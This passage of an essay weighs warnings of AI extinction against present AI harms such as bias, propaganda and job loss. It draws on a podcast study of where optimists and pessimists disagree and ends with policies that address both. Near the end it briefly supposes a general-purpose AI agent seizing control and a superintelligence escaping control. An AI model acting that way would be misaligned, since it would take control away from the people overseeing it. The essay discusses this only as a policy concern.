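In Vinsel's view, AI companies aren't solely responsible for distraction in research. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises his 2024 complaint that academics who publicly condemn the harms of technology often choose to study the latest hyped inventions, which few people use yet, instead of the technologies that are hurting people now.

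The warnings have reached lawmakers. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) notes that the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, echoed the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" in the European Parliament, and that Bengio later chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The EU's AI Act also regulates AI in hiring and policing, so concern about extinction evidently did not stop lawmakers from addressing more immediate harms. They might still have written stronger rules on discrimination if they had worried less about catastrophe.

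Warning of extinction may not be a very effective way to get attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have not produced sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They find that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health.

Exaggeration could also cause present harm more directly. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) argues that overstating what AI can do encourages people to use it in war and health care before it is ready, and to trust its mistakes. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments give this some support, since frightening headlines made AI seem more capable of causing catastrophe. The experiments did not test whether readers became more willing to rely on AI.

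### The opposite complaint

Some writers think talk of present harms is crowding out preparation for rare disasters. *Nature* published an editorial in 2023 titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the possibility of catastrophe deserves attention now. Some harm will always be more immediate than extinction, so a society that dealt with harms strictly in order of urgency would never prepare for it.

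Ridicule could have the same effect. Doyle observes that people have grown jaded by failed predictions, such as an ecologist's claim that no humans would be left on Earth by 2026, and may instinctively dismiss warnings about AI. Jones blames the people giving the warnings. He thinks AI-built bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure are real dangers, but that constant hyperbole makes the public less able to take them seriously. Both effects are plausible, but neither writer measures them.

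Debunking AI hype can also fail to address the harm AI does. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, published in Liberal Currents, describes the Trump administration's use of AI to produce propaganda and rewrite housing regulations. A system can help someone intimidate civil servants or confuse the public even if it does not live up to its advertising.

### How much of the quarrel is about evidence?

Critics often contrast speculation about extinction with the known effects of AI on work. Koçak and colleagues compared the debates on these two subjects in their study of podcast interviews. They looked for the root disagreements between optimists and pessimists, those that would remain if the others were settled.

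| What people disagree about | Extinction | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 47.8% |
| Present or past facts | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| Values | 11.1% | 6.7% |

The rest are disagreements about definitions. The argument about jobs depends on forecasts even more than the argument about extinction does, so job losses are a poor example of a harm that can be shown without speculation. Wrongful arrests and deepfakes are better examples, but the study didn't compare them.

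The study has no category for disputes about standards of evidence, such as how much proof a frightening claim needs, so it doesn't show how common they are. Some were probably counted under other categories. LeCun argues that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, while Yampolskiy replies that extinction allows no second chance. The researchers class this as a disagreement about facts. But the two men could agree on the history of technology and still disagree about whether it is relevant to a disaster that nobody survives.

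The speakers were podcast guests, not a sample of everyone in the debate. Language models extracted and classified their arguments. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, which is good evidence that the models extracted the arguments correctly, but not that they classified the disagreements correctly.

### Measures that address both

People who disagree about extinction can still support some of the same policies. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) reviews *Obsolete*, Garrison Lovely's book about the race to replace human labour. The reviewer concludes that managing both security dangers and job losses will mean taking on the AI industry's concentrated power. Jones wants companies to reveal more about their data and how their systems work, so that citizens can judge the risks for themselves.

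Gebru and Torres's preference for well-scoped systems might also appeal to people who fear extinction. Testers can check for racial bias in a program that only reads X-rays, and such a program is much less likely than a general-purpose agent to seize control of anything. The AI companies would lose the most from this approach, because they hope to sell a single system that can do almost any job.

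Other measures help mainly with one problem. Publishing training data would help artists discover whether a company had copied their work but would do little to keep a superintelligence under control. Limiting the size of training runs might prevent a superintelligence, but a biased hiring program would stay in use. Time and money spent on one measure may not be available for the other, so policies that address both problems reduce the conflict over priorities without removing it.
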